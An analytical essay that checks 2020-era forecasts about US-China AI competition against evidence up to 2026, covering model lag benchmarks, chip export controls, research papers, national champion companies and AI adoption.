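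So for facial recognition, Allison and Schmidt were probably right that the state's data helps Chinese companies. There are good reasons not to generalize. Police video happens to be almost exactly what a commercial face recognition product needs, and the state has far more of it than anyone else. Neither is true of the text that language models learn from, or of factory records. The economists also compared Chinese companies with one another, so their results cannot tell us how far ahead of American companies the data put them. (American authorities have faces too. Ding pointed out that the FBI had a database of 640 million, though that helps American companies only if they can train on it.)

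### Can a state direct its way to the front?

Frey and Osborne published their reply in June 2020, after Allison's essay in The National Interest but before his paper with Schmidt. They began with a 1988 New York Times report that American computer experts who had seen Japan's new machines no longer believed the United States had a wide lead. Japan never overtook the United States, and Frey and Osborne thought China was even less likely to do so.

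They reasoned that governments can plan imitation, because the goal is known, but not invention, because nobody knows in advance which experiment will work. The Soviet Union, Japan and South Korea had partly caught up through state-led industry. They argued that China had likewise done best at refining what others had invented, and that censorship and pressure to conform would make it harder for China to invent things itself. They expected AI to need further invention because systems that learned from enormous amounts of data were running into diminishing returns. They thought this might even lead to another "AI winter", a period in which funding dries up, but none followed.

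Allison and Schmidt accepted much of this argument. They thought the United States would have the advantage if progress came from breakthroughs, citing Frey and Osborne's article in the Belfer Center paper, and they wrote that companies would have to lead. The two sides disagreed about whether the coming decade would be one of breakthroughs or implementation. If it was one of implementation, a government that is good at catching up might do well under Frey and Osborne's own theory.

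Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technologies, while decentralized systems are better at the frontier, so a country has to change its institutions as it catches up. Japan is again his main example. By 1980 its autoworkers were 17% more productive than American ones, thanks to close coordination between manufacturers and suppliers. About two thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. When the advantage shifted to software and the internet, the same coordination kept new companies out, whereas American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T had opened the market to them.

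Frey thinks China is now making its institutions worse for innovation. He says licenses, credit and contracts go to politically reliable conglomerates, and provincial officials who used to experiment now chase crude targets such as patent counts. Allison and Schmidt had seen the competition between Chinese cities to meet targets as a strength. Frey's best counterexample to state direction is DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that he describes as innovative and short of political connections. But DeepSeek also complicates his argument, because it shows that China's system had left room for such a company. He also criticizes the United States, where he finds that a few large companies control too much of the market for AI models and chips.

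Some of Frey's evidence was already out of date. To show the limits of scale, he cites a score of about 5% for large language models on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, had announced in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the original version. That score does not prove that scale alone was enough, so his historical argument could still be right.

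There is also some doubt about how much the Chinese state was spending. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* reported that CSET researchers estimated China's public investment in AI research at a few billion dollars in 2018, about what Washington planned to spend in fiscal 2020. Other accounts had suggested tens of billions. Allison and Schmidt claimed only that Chinese investment in AI research had reached American levels, which fits the lower estimate. But a budget that only matches the American one seems weak evidence that mobilization gives China much of an advantage.

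### Ding on diffusion

Frey and Osborne did not challenge the other half of the 2020 argument, that China would win the decade if implementation mattered most, but Ding did. He separates innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new advances, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them throughout its economy. For a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries as electricity did, he thinks diffusion matters more for economic growth. The United States rose in the late nineteenth century without leading in the major inventions, because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost all of its industry. The postwar Soviet Union had many excellent scientists but failed to spread their discoveries.

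To measure the difference, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into two groups. Innovation indicators include the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. Diffusion indicators include the links between universities and business. He then averaged each country's rank within each group.

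| Average world rank (lower is better) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China almost matches the United States in innovation but is far behind in diffusion. American companies had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate, and companies often need cloud computing to use AI. In an index of access to information technology, China ranked 83rd, 67 places below the United States. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, which replies directly to the 2020 paper and to the Commission, Ding adds that by 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started using data-based predictions to improve their business. He blames this partly on internet censorship and government rules about where companies may store data, which together have cut small businesses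 off from foreign cloud services.

In the interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding explained that mobile payments such as WeChat Pay spread quickly because China had no established credit card system to displace, and because ordinary people can use a payment app without any special skill. To adopt cloud computing or industrial robots, however, a company needs trained engineers and experience with earlier generations of the technology. Ding expected AI to spread more like robots than like payments. If he is right, Allison and Schmidt generalized from the part of the economy where China was most unusual.

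This is a strong reply, but the evidence is indirect. Most of the figures concern older technologies, several date from 2017 or 2018, and the ranking depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. He acknowledges that latecomers sometimes adopt technology faster than pioneers. He also says that his argument is about economic growth and applies less to military power, which was half of what Allison and Schmidt meant by a full-spectrum competitor. Adoption was also slow in the United States, where only 7% of respondents to an April 2024 survey he cites used ChatGPT every day.

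He is a little unfair to group the 2020 paper with assessments that look only at innovation, because Allison and Schmidt cared a great deal about applications. But they assumed that data and engineers would be enough to put AI to use, and offered almost no evidence about whether ordinary Chinese companies were using it.

### The language model gap in 2023

By 2023 the argument had moved to language models, which the 2020 paper had not considered. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that regulation might slow American companies and let China or someone else move faster. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding answered this fear in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), judging that China trailed its competitors in language models by "years, not months".

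Ding and Xiao reviewed 26 Chinese language models from 2020 to 2022. Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Ding found no Chinese equivalent of InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to improve a model's answers, though he said he might have missed one. He thought the leading Chinese laboratories had less freedom to explore because they had to meet commercial targets, so they invested in an approach only after an American laboratory had shown that it worked.

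They also depended on American hardware. Of the models in the review, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese chips. One of the three was Huawei's PanGu-α, which its developers seem to have trained with much less computing power than is considered best practice. Toner, Xiao and Ding also listed censorship and a shortage of good Chinese-language text as obstacles. Allison and Schmidt had argued the opposite about data in 2020, treating it as China's great advantage.

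All of this describes the first half of 2023, and the situation changed quickly. In his later essay, Ding reports that Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large language models in those six months, and that some had since outperformed their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. He maintains his argument about diffusion, and cites a Chinese technology outlet's finding that many industrial companies were not really using the new models.

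## How the forecasts fared from 2022 to 2026

### Compute and the export controls

The language models that Ding and his colleagues compared in 2023 had changed what a country needs to lead in AI. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and by 2030 training a single model could take millions, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Allison and Schmidt had said little about computing power.

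In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it added further controls in 2023. The first Trump administration had already blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described these controls to a House committee in April 2026 (Chan 2026).

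The controls make the forecasts hard to test, because the 2020 paper and the Commission both predicted what would happen if nothing changed. The Commission had also urged tighter controls on chipmaking machines. If China has not overtaken the United States, the forecasts may have been wrong, or Washington may have changed the outcome by acting on the warnings.

Chinese laboratories needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, and most of that delay came before the US export controls of October 2022. The gap has shrunk since then. The controls may have stopped China from closing it completely, but they can't explain why China was behind to begin with. Washington also did not follow all of the advice. The Commission wanted more skilled immigrants, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index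 Report 2026*.

### The dated forecasts

The table pairs each forecast with the closest available measure. The lags in months come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, and from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The data on chips and compute and the scores in the third row also come from Epoch AI, and the data on papers come from Stanford HAI.

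| Forecast | Measure | Latest result | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison and Schmidt, 2020: a narrow US lead for five years, then China passes quickly | Months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one | 7 on average from 2023 to 2025; about 8 in April 2026 | Has not happened |
| Allen Institute, cited in the 2020 paper: China leads in the most-cited 1% of AI papers by 2025 | Countries behind the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year | United States 46, China 41 in 2024 | Unclear, and close |
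| Work, 2021: China could catch up in algorithms in five to ten years | Scores of two models trained with similar compute | Chinese model 145, American model 140 in mid-2025 | Plausible |
| Allison and Schmidt, 2020: the US keeps its lead in advanced semiconductors for a decade | Huawei's output of AI computing power as a share of Nvidia's | Under 4% in 2026 | Right so far |
| The Commission, 2021: China could take first place within a decade if trends do not change | Where the world's AI compute has gone since 2022 | 72% to the United States, about 10% to China | Open until 2031 |

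### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures China's lag as the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the lag has varied from four to 14 months. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. These scores also count against RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, which forecast in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models that year.

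CAISI borrows a method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

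The gap depends heavily on the test. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems DeepSeek V4 got 97% and GPT-5.5 100%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they got 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results probably deserve more weight. DeepSeek's own choice of tests put V4 level with American models about two months old, though its technical paper conceded a lag of three to six months, as CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, reported. (CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.)

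Other measures show China much closer. One is Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). That gap had effectively closed by March 2026, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* (2026), from ciw.news. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall in performance at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%.

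These results are compatible with a lag of several months. Voters on Arena mostly ask for things that many models now do well, and percentage gaps shrink when both sides approach the top of a test. Harder tasks still separate the models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, finished just behind the best American models on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. In October Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, from China's Z.ai, six to seven months behind in the same field. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.)

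It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing the export controls and an American crackdown on copying. CFR suggested in the spring that the gap might widen because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research.

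The first half of the 2020 forecast was correct, as the United States kept a narrow lead for five years. The second half, in which China then quickly overtakes it, has not come true in the 16 months since.

### Papers and algorithms

The projection about papers is harder to check, because Stanford HAI counts the top 100 papers of each year and not the top 1%. It credits a paper once to every country with an author on it. The American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024 while the Chinese count rose from 33 to 41. With about 258,000 AI papers published in 2024, the top 1% would be roughly 2,600 papers, a much larger group. China also received 20.6% of all citations to AI papers that year, against 12.6% for the United States. If China leads overall and nearly ties at the very top, it may already lead in the top 1%, and the projection could turn out to be right. (The database lacks a country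 for 39% of the papers, so none of these shares is exact.)

No standard measure exists for algorithms. A rough one is to compare models trained with the same amount of compute, since better algorithms get more out of it. In Epoch AI's data, two models from the summer of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each took about 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. The Chinese model scored 145 and the American one 140. This is weak evidence, because it is only one pair, the margins of error overlap slightly, and OpenAI may have kept its best methods for the models it sells.

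Some of the Chinese models' performance also comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have documented large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed the ones it documented to Chinese laboratories including DeepSeek. Chan called the campaigns serious but thought they could not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese laboratories had also published real innovations. DeepSeek, for instance, developed a method that cuts the computation a model needs to relate the words in a long text to one another, which Z.ai adopted. Work's five-to-ten-year range began only in April 2026, but his estimate looks reasonable on this evidence.

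### Chips and computing power

Allison and Schmidt's safest forecast was about chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Memory limits Huawei most at first, but later the weaker performance of each chip matters more, because export controls keep the company on older manufacturing processes. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

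Epoch AI estimates each country's compute by tracking chips through customs records and adding the chips China makes itself. These estimates may miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. Even if China's 10% share in the table leaves out all of these chips, its true share would be only about 15%. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which is generally legal and isn't included in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

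Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run by making large-scale compute scarce, but also pushed Beijing into a national effort to build its own chip industry. Nvidia alone held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023. In 2025, Chinese chips made up 41% of it. But Chinese factories still lack ASML's best machines and have to make advanced chips on older ones, which raises costs and produces more defective chips.

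CFR warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington allowed H200 sales, but Beijing added its own restriction, requiring companies to get approval before buying. As of this spring, China had apparently bought none, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay by Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for American companies.

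The American lead still depends on Taiwan, as Work warned, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip there. Epoch AI now estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies as the United States is.

### The national champions

Allison and Schmidt expected China's government to speed up AI by backing five companies. One of the five has become a leading developer of models. Stanford HAI lists the organizations that released the most notable AI models in 2025, using Epoch AI's hand-picked database, and Alibaba comes third in the world with 11. Baidu has one. Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime do not appear. (They may be doing well in other ways, since the list counts only models.)

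The other Chinese companies on the list are mostly newcomers. DeepSeek has four models, while Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance have three each and MiniMax has two. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Moonshot raised money from private investors, including one of the champions, its rival Alibaba. Graylin writes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. He also argues that companies released open-weight models for commercial reasons. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, for example, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers.

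*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens in China, nearly the reverse of what the 2020 paper described. Competition helped Chinese language models more than the choice of champions did, which fits Frey's argument about decentralized innovation better than Allison and Schmidt's.

Investment figures also count against the claim that China had an advantage in mobilizing resources. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese total of $12.4 billion, according to ciw.news. The comparison leaves out Chinese state funds, which are large. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture fund with robotics as a main target. But four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Allison and Schmidt did not foresee that the largest mobilization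 of resources for AI would be American and mostly private.

State direction has been more effective in hardware and manufacturing. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Chan reports that local governments have set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. These laboratories are close to the kind of official help with data that Allison and Schmidt had in mind.

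### Who is putting AI to use

There is much less evidence on whether China has passed the United States in applying AI. Chinese policy does emphasize applying it. The "AI Plus" program aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services, and Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about this than about building a machine with general human-level intelligence.

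In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a commentary for the Stimson Center, Burrows (2026) goes further and says China may be years ahead in deployment. He cites 18 fully automated port terminals, DeepSeek's use in 260 hospitals, and a survey in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. He adds that only 40% of American and European companies have built AI into their work, but he gives no matching figure for Chinese companies, so this doesn't show that China is ahead. Counts of robots and automated ports are also an uncertain measure of AI use, and China's totals would be high anyway because it employs about eight times as many factory workers as the United States. This evidence doesn't resolve Ding's doubts about whether ordinary Chinese companies use AI.

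China's six leading AI companies, however, together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Low prices and free models explain part of the gap, so revenue understates how much people use Chinese AI.

Open-weight models are China's clearest success. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Cost is one reason. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests.

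American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding company Cursor turned out to have built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi. This complicates the idea of a national advantage in implementation, because when Airbnb saves money by using Qwen, an American company benefits and Alibaba may earn nothing.

The other half of the 2020 claim of parity concerned military AI, for which public evidence is even scarcer. Graylin argues that the Pentagon's approval process, which can take more than a year, leaves US forces with old models, and that Chinese agencies face fewer delays. He does not show, however, that Chinese forces use AI better.

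Graylin and Burrows both conclude that deployment will decide the contest. Graylin reasons that leads at the frontier are brief and that cheap copies follow quickly, so the gains go to whoever uses AI most widely. The 2020 paper made the same argument about implementation, but it also emphasized data. The main objection is that a short lead could become a lasting one if AI takes over AI research. Schmidt himself has made a version of this objection.

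### Schmidt and Allison since 2021

Schmidt has changed his estimate several times. In October 2023 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was leading. In November 2024, at another Harvard event, moderated by Allison, he said the country was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson reported. Schmidt told Allison that the successor to his book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area".

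His reasons had changed as well. He now credited China with government subsidies and more electric power, and said both countries had large data sources. He said he and other experts had expected hardware limits to hold China back, and that "it worked for a while", but that Chinese companies had since matched American chips.

Schmidt was probably wrong about the lead and the chips. Every frontier model in Epoch AI's index at that time was American, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia two years later. His point about electricity was stronger. China uses about twice as much of it as the United States, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*, and can plan new supply centrally. Schmidt also thought that the first country to build AI as capable as a human scientist would gain a profound advantage, and that even a lead of a few months could grow. On that view, a lag of seven or eight months matters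 a great deal.

By August 2025, when the five years of the 2020 forecast ran out, Schmidt's emphasis had shifted again. In a New York Times essay, he and the technology writer Selina Xu warned that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI, and that the United States could fall behind because China was more intent on using existing technology. Schmidt had returned to implementation, where he and Allison had expected China to win. Allison's view is harder to follow, since the Crimson's account of the 2024 event gives only Schmidt's assessment of the race.
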